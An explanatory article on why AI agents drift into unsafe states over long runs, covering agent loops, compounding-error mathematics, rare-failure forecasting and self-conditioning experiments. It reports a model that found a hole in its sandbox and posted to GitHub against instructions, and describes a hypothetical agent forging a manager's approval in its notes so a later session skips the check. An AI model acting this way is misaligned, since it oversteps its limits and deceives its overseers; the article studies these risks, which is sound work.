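# How AI agents steer themselves into unsafe states over long trajectories

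## How an agent produces its own inputs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a command line, in a loop. The model has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The agent acts, reads the result and acts again, for a few minutes or for several days. Each result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action, so the agent's early actions determine much of what it faces later. Over a long run, these actions can lead it into a situation where it behaves far worse than it did in any test, even though nobody steered it there.

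The problem is older than language models. By 2010, researchers had described it in a program trained to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player. It has since become a practical problem for AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, because the model had behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

### The agent loop

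Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the model's reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text again. This growing text is the model's only memory of the run.

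In a hypothetical example, a manager asks an agent to find a March afternoon when all eight members of the purchasing team can attend a training session, and to book a room, order lunch and send invitations.

1. The text holds the standing instructions, the tool list and the manager's request. The model reasons that it needs the calendars first, and writes a tool call asking for all eight. The reasoning and the call both join the text.
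2. The harness adds the tool's output: seven calendars and an error message, because Dana's calendar is private. The model notes that the other seven are free on the 12th and that it should ask Dana. It decides to check the rooms before it does so.
3. The booking tool returns two free rooms, and the model books the larger. A confirmation enters the text. Something has also changed outside the text, since nobody else can now have that room.
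4. The model opens four caterers' menus, which are long. The text nears the limit of what the model can read at once, so the harness has the model write a summary and puts it in place of the old text. The summary reads: team free on 12 March, room booked, choosing a caterer. Dana's private calendar has dropped out.
5. Working from the summary, the model orders lunch for eight. It then saves a note to a file for later sessions: "12 March confirmed with team."
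6. It sends the invitations and tells the manager that the date suits everyone.

This has caused no harm yet, and Dana may well be free. The last message is a reasonable conclusion from the text in the model's context, but that text contains an error the model wrote itself. Another session that opens the note next week will treat the date as confirmed.

Replacing a long text with a summary, as in step 4, is called compaction. Codex does it automatically once the conversation passes a set length. In an early version, the user asked for it and the model wrote an ordinary summary. The newer version returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so a person can no longer simply read what the model carried forward. Compaction matters because runs are long. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, and that its main product is often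 the code it leaves on the user's machine, which the closing message only describes.

### Trajectories, states and tests

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs in one run. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting when agents will break a safety rule, leaves out the reasoning and defines a trajectory as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed after it. The context is the text that the model reads before its next step, including any remaining record of its earlier steps. The context can omit parts of the trajectory. In the office task, Dana's private calendar was no longer in the context after step 4, though it remained in the trajectory.

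An unsafe state is a context, together with the state of the outside world, in which the agent's next steps are much more likely than usual to cause serious harm or break its limits, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *SafetyDrift* gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and later sends an email. Either action is fine alone, but in that order they can leak data. The state became unsafe when the agent, which could already send data outside, read the passwords into its context, some time before it sent any email. The paper uses the term "safety drift" for the general pattern in which a sequence violates a safety property even though every action passes when judged in isolation. A judge who had the whole record at the time of the email would have a fair chance of catching the violation, so detection depends heavily on how much history the judge sees.

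Most older tests are single-step evaluations, in which the tester writes a context, the model responds once, and the tester judges that response. This estimates the per-step failure rate, the probability that the next step is an unsafe action given the current context. Such a test suits a chatbot that answers one question. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) formally contrasts a single-turn model, which answers from a fixed context or after one isolated tool call, with an agent, which keeps adjusting to a growing record of actions and observations, so that no one can assess the safety of a step without the steps around it. *TRACE* (2026) describes safety evaluation as having expanded from local outputs to full trajectories, where evidence of a problem may be spread over many turns.

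A single-step test might well ask the office agent what it would do about a private calendar. The agent would say it would ask Dana, and it would pass. But it failed when its context contained a cheerful summary and no mention of Dana, and a tester would be unlikely to think of writing that context.

How often an agent meets each kind of context when it acts on its own is its state distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it exactly. Call the rule by which a system chooses its actions its policy, π. Let dₜ(π) be the distribution of states at step t when the system has followed π from the first step up to step t − 1. Over a run of T steps the state distribution is the average

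d(π) = (1/T) Σₜ dₜ(π).

The distribution of states an agent encounters, d(π), changes with its policy π. When the environment is complicated and its workings are unknown, as in any real office, nobody can calculate d(π) in advance. Ross and colleagues point out that the only way to learn about it is to run the policy and observe which states it reaches.

### Three ways to meet a rare input

Any current model probably behaves well in nearly every context and badly in a few strange ones. Training usually aims at good average performance. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that such training can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful behaviour. Researchers usually estimate that probability by looking for inputs that trigger the behaviour, but there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

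In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), separated two kinds of rare failure, using himself as the example. On one day in a million, he might have a destructive urge. Running many copies of him together deals with that, because several copies are very unlikely to go wrong on the same day. But there may also be situations that make him misbehave every time, such as reading a clever argument for sabotage, and these would make every copy misbehave too. He called such a situation an "attack", which he defined as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, so the term also covers messages that no attacker wrote.

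That leaves open how the agent comes to meet the situation, and it can happen in three ways.

A system may encounter a bad input by chance in ordinary use. The risk then depends on how common such inputs are and how many inputs the system handles. Christiano guessed at the numbers for a careful human overseer. Ten people could generate about two million random queries in a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100million such queries would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. His guesses illustrate how the risk can be estimated when bad inputs arise by chance, by multiplying the number of inputs by the estimated rate of bad ones.

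An adversary may also search for the bad input, and its rarity then protects the agent much less than it would under random sampling. Christiano suspected that even a little selection would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often. Such attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model drops its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file for the agent to read. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classes both as "exogenous" threats, those that external adversaries start. It separates them from flaws inherent in the agent and from threats that arise in feedback loops between the agent and its surroundings. This scheme sorts threats by where they originate, which is slightly different from how the agent reached the bad input. For example, a flaw inherent in the model can have no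 effect for years until a feedback loop produces the context that triggers it.

An agent's own actions may also lead it into an unsafe state. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives one reason to expect this. A single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has well under a one in ten thousand chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such numbers will almost certainly exceed it. Picking the extreme from many options makes a very unlikely result nearly certain. Garrabrant states that this holds for any optimization, with or without an adversary. An agent that tries one approach after another until something works is doing this kind of search. It is searching for a way to finish the task, not for its own weak spots, so the argument applies only where the states that complete the task overlap with the states in which the model behaves badly.

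OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company asked its long-running model to work on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was working in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job. OpenAI writes that, in general, its previous models stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user, whereas the new one often kept trying.

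The earlier models seldom or never spent an hour trying to get around a barrier. Nobody knows how they would have behaved at that point, and a test set built around their habits would have had little reason to include it. OpenAI gives no count of runs, so the size of the change is unknown, though its direction is clear enough. Part of the change may be due to greater ability, since the earlier models were not only less persistent but also failed to find a hole in the barrier.

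An agent's actions affect the inputs it receives later, which distinguishes its own conduct from chance and from an adversary as a source of failure. Let f(π, s) be the per-step failure rate of policy π in state s. A single-step evaluation estimates the average of f over states the tester chose, but the failure rate in use is the average of f over d(π), the distribution of states the agent brings about. Replacing the model changes d(π) but leaves the tester's states the same. A model that does better on every input is therefore safer against chance or a fixed set of attacks, but is not necessarily safer when it produces its own inputs. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 40 per cent of the runs in which it has spent an hour trying to get past a barrier, but only one run in a thousand gets that far. A new model misbehaves in 20 per cent of such runs, but one run in twenty gets that far. The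 new model is half as likely to misbehave once it reaches that state, but these failures occur 25 times as often across all runs.

Those figures are invented, but *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) measures something similar on a much smaller scale, during training. The model being trained usually differs a little from the version that produced the training samples, and the paper tracks this gap at each token (a word or piece of a word) in long outputs. The difference in how the two versions choose the next token stays fairly stable, but the difference in which states they are likely to have reached keeps growing towards the later positions. Checking that two models behave alike at each step therefore does not establish that they reach the same states. A long run can also go wrong with only a few such differences, because a modest failure rate per step can add up to a high one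 per run.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) treat an output as an action when it changes what the program will perceive later. Once outputs do that, they argue, deployment "could lose all resemblance to the training phase". They add that most formal results on learning by imitation assume an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after each crash. That assumption fits office work poorly. A sales representative's relationship with a client does not restart, and no simulation will cover everything the client may want.

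Much alignment writing recommends planning for the worst case, but *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) argues that people conflate several distinct reasons for doing so. One reason to worry about an input that almost never occurs is that an intelligent enemy might produce it. Another is that an agent's own actions might lead to it, which can happen even on a private network with trusted users. Christiano had a similar worry, that a group of well-behaved reasoners might ask what the user wants, then which behaviour best serves those wants, and through these innocent steps end up resisting human correction.

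Real cases often combine outside causes with the agent's own behavior. An adversary plants instructions in a web page, but an agent that opens 300 pages is more likely to encounter them than one that opens three. In the GitHub case, two sets of instructions conflicted from the start, by bad luck, and the model's persistence turned that conflict into unsafe behavior.

### Accident, drift and deliberate setup

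An agent's own conduct can take it into an unsafe state in different ways, and the office task can serve for all of them.

The simplest way an agent produces its own inputs is by accident. It makes an error, the error enters its context, and later steps build on it. Suppose an agent is arranging an event for the 12th, and it leaves a line out of a summary, so its notes wrongly list the date as confirmed. When Dana replies that she has a client meeting that day, the agent treats her reply as a mix-up and moves the client meeting, interfering with her work.

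In drift, the agent's character or goals shift during the run without any plan. An agent asked to find a date that suits everyone may, after fifty messages from an impatient manager, be working to defend the 12th of March instead. No single message marks the change. Forgetting instructions falls somewhere between drift and accident. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

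In deliberate setup, an agent acts now to create a later situation in which it will behave differently. Suppose that orders above a certain sum need the manager's approval. The agent writes in its notes that the manager has approved, because a later session will read the note and spend the money without asking. Waiting for a trigger that the agent did nothing to bring about is related, but it is not deliberate setup.

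An agent might write "approved by manager" in a file because it misread an email, because over many hours it gradually began writing whatever kept the work moving, or to plant the note for a later session to find. The text is the same in each case, but the agent's behavior would differ in other circumstances. If no later session could open the file, an agent that had misread the email would still write the note, while one that meant to plant it would have no reason to.

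## How a rare failure becomes likely over many steps

The chance that something goes wrong in a long run depends on the failure rate per step, the number of steps, and how much one step affects the next. The simplest calculation treats the steps as independent and gives a useful baseline.

### A constant failure rate

Let p be the probability that a step fails, and assume that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The agent gets through one step without failing with probability 1 − p, and through T steps with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

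1 − (1 − p)^T.

If the chance of failure at each step (p) is 1 in 100,000 and the run has 500 steps (T), the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5 per cent. While pT is well below 1, this risk is close to pT, so doubling the steps roughly doubles it. As pT grows, the risk rises more slowly, and a 1 per cent failure rate over 100 steps gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to ordinary failures, where an agent doesn't complete its task. He used results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measuring each task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. If the failure rate is constant, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so at twice its half-life an agent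 succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The tasks it completes 99 per cent of the time are only about a seventieth as long as its half-life. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, failing any one of which fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

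If the failure rate per step is constant, an agent 400 steps into a run is as likely to fail at the next step as one that has just started, and 25 runs of 20 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 500 steps. Neither holds once the agent's earlier steps can change the rate.

### A rate that depends on the context

An agent's failure rate in use is the average of the per-step failure rate f over its own state distribution d. Written out for separate contexts s, this is

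Σ d(s) f(s),

summed over all contexts, and the expected number of failures in a run is T times this. Ross and colleagues write the total cost of a policy in the same way. A single-step evaluation uses the same f(s), but weights it by how often the tester picks each context.

An invented example with two kinds of context shows how much the weights matter. In ordinary contexts the agent fails once in 100,000 steps. In drifted contexts, perhaps after its notes have gone wrong, it fails on 2 per cent of steps. It starts in an ordinary context, and at each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of moving into a drifted one. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two failure rates, a for the chance of drifting and r for the chance of recovering from drift at each step. Let o and d now stand for the probabilities that the agent has not yet failed and is in an ordinary or a drifted context. One step changes them to

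o′ = o(1 − p₀)(1 − a) + d(1 − p₁)r

d′ = o(1 − p₀)a + d(1 − p₁)(1 − r).

After 500 repetitions starting from o = 1 and d = 0, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − o − d. Without drift, it is 0.5 per cent, as before. Drift raises it to 13.4 per cent if the chance of recovery is 5 per cent per step, and to 36.5 per cent if there is no recovery.

A rough calculation supports the last figure. About 39 per cent of runs drift at some point in 500 steps. A drifted agent fails after 50 steps on average, so most of those runs end in failure, and the exceptions are mainly runs that drifted near the end. If the agent can recover, it has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each drifted step and a 4.9 per cent chance of returning to normal without failing, so about 29 per cent of drifted periods end in failure.

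| Change to the example | No recovery | 5% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 13.4% |
| Ordinary failure rate cut to zero | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Drifted failure rate halved, to 1% | 33.0% | 8.2% |
| Chance of drifting halved, to 0.05% | 20.5% | 7.2% |

A company that fixed every failure in ordinary contexts would barely change the risk of a long run. Halving the chance of drifting nearly halves the risk in both columns. Better behaviour in drifted contexts helps a good deal if the agent can recover, because it is then more likely to recover before it fails. If it can't recover, it usually has time to fail anyway. Doubling the recovery chance to 10 per cent lowers the risk from 13.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent.

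In the version with 5 per cent recovery, after about the first fifty steps of a run, agents that haven't yet failed spend only about 1.4 per cent of their steps in drifted contexts, but those steps account for about 97 per cent of the failures. Someone reading a random page of the log would almost certainly see an agent behaving well.

The average failure rate is not enough to determine the risk of a run either, because failures cluster. Suppose that nothing stops the agent after a failure and that it never recovers from drift. Over 500 steps, it then spends an average of 21 per cent of its time in drifted contexts, and its average failure rate is 0.43 per cent per step. The constant-rate formula would turn that average into an 88 per cent chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 36.5 per cent. Runs have 2.1 failures on average, but most have none, and the rest have an average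 of nearly six.

The length of each run now matters too, even when the total number of steps is the same. Without recovery, 25 separate runs of 20 steps, each starting fresh, have an 8.5 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A single run of 500 steps has more than four times that chance.

### Whether real agents' failure rates change during a run

*SafetyDrift* fits a model of this kind to data. It ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and gave each step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. Counting the moves between levels gives a table of probabilities, and raising that table to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step and a 46 per cent chance within five steps.

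The chance of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the kind of task. From a "mild" state, it was 85 per cent in research and communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5 per cent from any level. Pooling the tasks makes "mild" look more dangerous than "critical", because mild states were disproportionately common in the communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation.

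These rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. The labels mostly depended on which tool the agent used, so an email sent after the agent had read sensitive data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts. The risk levels also could never fall, which amounts to setting r to zero. Because of this design, every agent in the model ends in a violation given enough steps, so the result doesn't measure how often agents recover.

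There is little evidence on how often agents recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from software and computer-use tasks and found that agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake. But the mistakes came from failed runs, which naturally contain few successful recoveries.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, measured how much each step depends on the one before it. The study compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and marked each call to a tool that most successful runs had not used. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be marked too, against a base rate of 18.1 per cent. The increase was slightly smaller in successful runs. Part of it may be harmless, since an agent that opens an unusual tool will often use it several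 times in a row. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the assumption that steps are independent.

Whether the failure rate rises over a whole task is less clear. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates systematically decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the success curves behind this conclusion can't support it. If every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others, agents fail the harder tasks early. The long successes then come mostly from the easier tasks, and the combined curve looks like a falling rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that the usual curves are compatible even with a rate that rises within every task.

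Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the two one-hour successes are more likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data. For five frontier models in the earlier of two releases, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and human completion time may be too loose a measure of difficulty to support that assumption. Zhao concludes that only experiments that run the same task at several lengths could settle the question.

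### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much loss the mismatch between tested and visited states can cause. Their learner copies an expert, such as a human driver. On the states the expert visits, it chooses a different action with average probability ε, and the loss at each step is at most 1. If the learner's actions didn't affect which states it visited, it would make about εT mistakes in T steps. Because they do, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

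*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains this with the racing game. The program steers slightly wrong, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the screen shows a view that rarely came up when the human drove, so the program is more likely to err again. The usual test did not reveal this problem, because the program's error on unseen images from the human's driving was close to its training error. Yet the program averaged three or four failures a lap, and no amount of extra training data from the human fixed this.

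One factor of T comes from the number of chances to leave the expert's path. The other comes from what can follow. After the first mistake the learner is in states that ε says nothing about, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. If the chance of leaving were ε at each step, the total would be at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The worst case is higher than this because ε is only an average over the steps. All the error could fall on the first step. The learner would then go wrong immediately with probability εT, and if it did, it could make mistakes on all T steps, giving an expected total of εT² mistakes. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 500 steps, the expected total is 0.05 mistakes if errors don't compound and 25 in the worst case.

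Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to a language model. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to predict from its own previous output. One wrong item makes those after it wrong, until a second error cancels the first. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the program would average half a mistake over 500 items if it always saw the correct previous item, but Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 92 when it runs on its own predictions.

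Similarly, in the two-context example without recovery, doubling the run from 500 to 1,000 steps raises the expected number of failures about 3.5 times, from 2.1 to 7.4.

But the loss reaches this bound only in problems where a mistake can't be undone. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, uTε, in which ε is the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. (Training on the learner's own states, which a later section describes, is aimed at this case.) Bagnell similarly advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can propagate. In the two-context example, a 5 per cent chance of recovery shortens the average drifted spell from 50 steps to about 14.

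The square also disappears when a disaster counts only once, such as deleting a company's only database. The learner can't do worse than the expert unless it first leaves the expert's path, so the extra risk is at most εT. But ε must then count every departure from the expert, however harmless it looks, and departures are far more common than disasters. In the two-context example, the departures are the drifts and the rare ordinary failures, which together occur on about 0.1 per cent of steps. The upper bound over 500 steps is therefore about 50 per cent, and the actual risk was 36.5 per cent.

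### When the growth is avoided

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that copying an expert is less fragile than the older result suggests. The older analysis scales up the error at each step to the whole run, while Foster, Block and Misra consider the probability that the learner and the expert differ anywhere in a run. The two see the same states until they first differ. So if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and the change in state distribution adds nothing to it.

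Let R be the most that a whole run can gain or lose. The learner's extra loss is at most R times the chance that it acts differently from the demonstrator at least once in the run. Foster and colleagues prove that, with suitable training on n complete demonstrations, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with no factor of T, the number of steps. If R is fixed, this bound on the extra loss does not grow with the length of the run. If each step can add a loss of 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

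The proof requires the learner to be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did, and to use the same parameters at every step. Language models normally meet both conditions when they learn from text. The proof also assumes realizability, which means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. If the closest available copy still errs at rate ε on the expert's states, a learner trained to minimise its number of errors can again accumulate a total error of εT². If the expert sometimes acts at random, and every step can add 1 to the total error, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², even if the expert corrects the learner as it practises.

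In experiments by Foster and colleagues, programs that copied a simulated walking figure and an Atari player did no worse as the runs got longer. But in a task closer to language, closing nested brackets in the right order, the gap between learner and expert grew with length. They suggest that longer sequences require a more complex network to represent the expert, which makes realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert, harder to satisfy.

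For an agent doing office work, the realizability condition is the one least likely to hold. Bagnell calls it "generally far too strict" for practical problems. People doing office work also vary in what they do, and companies now train agents partly by rewarding results, which neither theorem covers. Error that grows with the square of the number of steps is therefore a real possibility for such an agent, but the theory doesn't establish that it is the usual case.

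### Forecasting rare failures from sampled queries

A company that wants to know its risk before release has to estimate failure rates too small to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that one query can give different outputs each time. A query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in 1 per cent of attempts. They call this the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

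1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the constant-rate formula with a separate rate for each query.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than any in the test. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each of the ten highest probabilities in the test to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, these scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. By extending the line, they can use the worst queries in a test of 1,000 to estimate the worst in 100,000.

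The method has worked fairly well where it has been checked. In forecasts of whether Claude models would give out information on dangerous chemical and biological substances, the risk predicted from 900 test queries was within a factor of ten of the risk across 90,000 queries in 86 per cent of cases. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, although a model's answers to such questions may not reliably predict what it does when it can act. No deployment was more than a thousand times the size of its test.

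All of this assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say that they did not study what happens when it fails. Past queries may be a good guide to future ones for a chatbot, but the assumption fails for an agent because the agent's own outputs determine most of its later inputs.

In the two-context example, a tester might draw 1,000 ordinary contexts and measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in each. The forecast risk over 500 steps would be 0.5 per cent, but the actual risk without recovery is 36.5 per cent. Drawing a million ordinary contexts would give the same wrong answer more precisely, because the method extrapolates to the worst cases in the population the tester sampled from, which contains no drifted contexts.

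Sampling from the agent's own past runs would solve much of this problem. With 5 per cent recovery, 1,000 steps drawn at random from long runs would include about 14 drifted ones, enough to show that something was wrong. The steps would have to come from many runs, because drifted steps occur in blocks and 1,000 steps from two runs may contain none. Short trial runs would miss most of the drift. The sample also goes out of date when the company changes the model.

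Several methods estimate rare failures more efficiently, but the tester still controls the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst case among unseen queries from a fixed pool. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) requires an explicit reference distribution of prompts, and *SCARCE* (2026) models a population of users with a set fraction of hostile ones.

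Other work fixes only the starting input and looks for rare outcomes in what the model does next, which is closer to an agent's situation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) generates many partial outputs and devotes more sampling to the informative ones. The paper estimates such small probabilities because a one-in-a-million behaviour may still occur thousands of times a day.

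In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it often produces the bad outcome. They sample from the copy and weight each sample by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's. This estimates the original model's rate without waiting for the event to occur naturally. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests that were easiest to verify, on events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion.

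The method could in principle cover a whole agent run, since the tools would respond to a given action in the same way whichever model took it, so only the model's choices would need reweighting. Yang and colleagues present it partly as a way to assess agents over long horizons. So far they have tested it on models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and on properties of generated text. Long outputs are also an obstacle because the correction for each sample is a product of one ratio per token. Small differences between the copy and the original therefore multiply, and a handful of samples can dominate the estimate.

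## How an agent's mistakes lead to further mistakes

An agent's own mistakes are the simplest candidate for what moves it into a worse state, a question the two-context example left open. A mistake can leave wrong information that later steps carry forward, as when the office agent worked from a summary that omitted Dana. It can also make new mistakes more likely, because a language model tends to continue the kind of text in its context, and a record full of errors looks like the work of an agent that makes errors. Researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

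### The running-sum experiment

An agent can fail a long task because it plans badly or lacks knowledge, and either would hide the effect of earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) therefore tested only execution, the carrying out of a plan, by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it received one word, looked up the number, added that number to a running total and wrote down the new total.

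In this first test, the models' accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on. All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. If accuracy per step were constant, a small improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake in half its runs from 69 to 693.

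Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A mistake therefore counted only on the turn where it occurred, so the falling accuracy reflected new mistakes.

Those new mistakes might have come from the growing amount of text, since models often do worse with longer inputs. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, although the history did not get longer.

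Larger models performed better over long tasks. The largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the same ability that lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A history of wrong sums gives the model examples of getting sums wrong. A test that always supplies a correct history would miss this drop in accuracy.

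A wrong value can also survive without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model process a long list of records and number each one. At about step 100, Serval changed the latest number in the model's own history to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still wrong 20 steps later. In a second set of runs, Serval put the correct count in front of every later message, and the model returned to it within two steps. Under the running-sum scoring, each step after the change would have counted as correct, because the model added one each time.

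### What explicit reasoning changes

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which made them reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, which may have shifted them away from likely continuations and toward correct answers. It may also have helped that the context no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues read what the models wrote and found no references to earlier answers.

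Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did telling models to recheck their previous total each time. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up their context and they then failed sooner. The thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Deleting old turns helped considerably, but that fix is better suited to a running sum, where only the last total matters, than to most office work.

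Earlier mistakes can mislead reasoning models too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, sometimes with a wrong solution to the same problem. They told the models to check that solution before solving the problem afresh. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 52 to 19 per cent. GPT-5 fell from 87.5 to 82 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro from 94 to 90. That set had only 13 problems, so the small differences are unreliable, and on some other sets the strongest models lost no accuracy.

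Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that models given the draft produced solutions closer to it in structure than models working from scratch did, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. When they correctly rejected the draft, Nvidia's Nemotron models did about as well as they did without it, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse.

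This result may differ from the running-sum result because a reasoning model can ignore an old total but has more reason to reread a failed attempt at the problem it is still trying to solve. An agent stuck at an obstacle fills its context with such attempts. Most of the drafts came from other models, so this experiment tests the effect of errors in the context generally, not just the model's own. However, GPT-OSS-20B also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

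In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), both reasoning models and ordinary ones were less likely to get an item right the more earlier items they had got wrong, though code was a partial exception. This correlation doesn't show that early errors caused later ones, because a hard task would produce both. Very small models show an extreme form of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compared the probability of a tool call, relative to other candidate actions, before and after a model was shown that same call failing. For a model with 360 million parameters, that probability rose from 9 to 86 per cent on a code-repair task.

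### Similar failures in more realistic tasks

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside arithmetic, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three tests of agents. GAIA asks research questions that require tools, ALFWorld sets household tasks in a simulated home described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. They reviewed other researchers' notes on why each run failed by hand, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run could not recover. They estimate that roughly 20 per cent of the GAIA failures, 48 per cent of the ALFWorld failures and 33 per cent of the WebShop failures resemble self-conditioning.

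In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paged through irrelevant results. In one ALFWorld run, an early memory note left out which objects the agent had visited and what it had done there, and every later note left out the same details.

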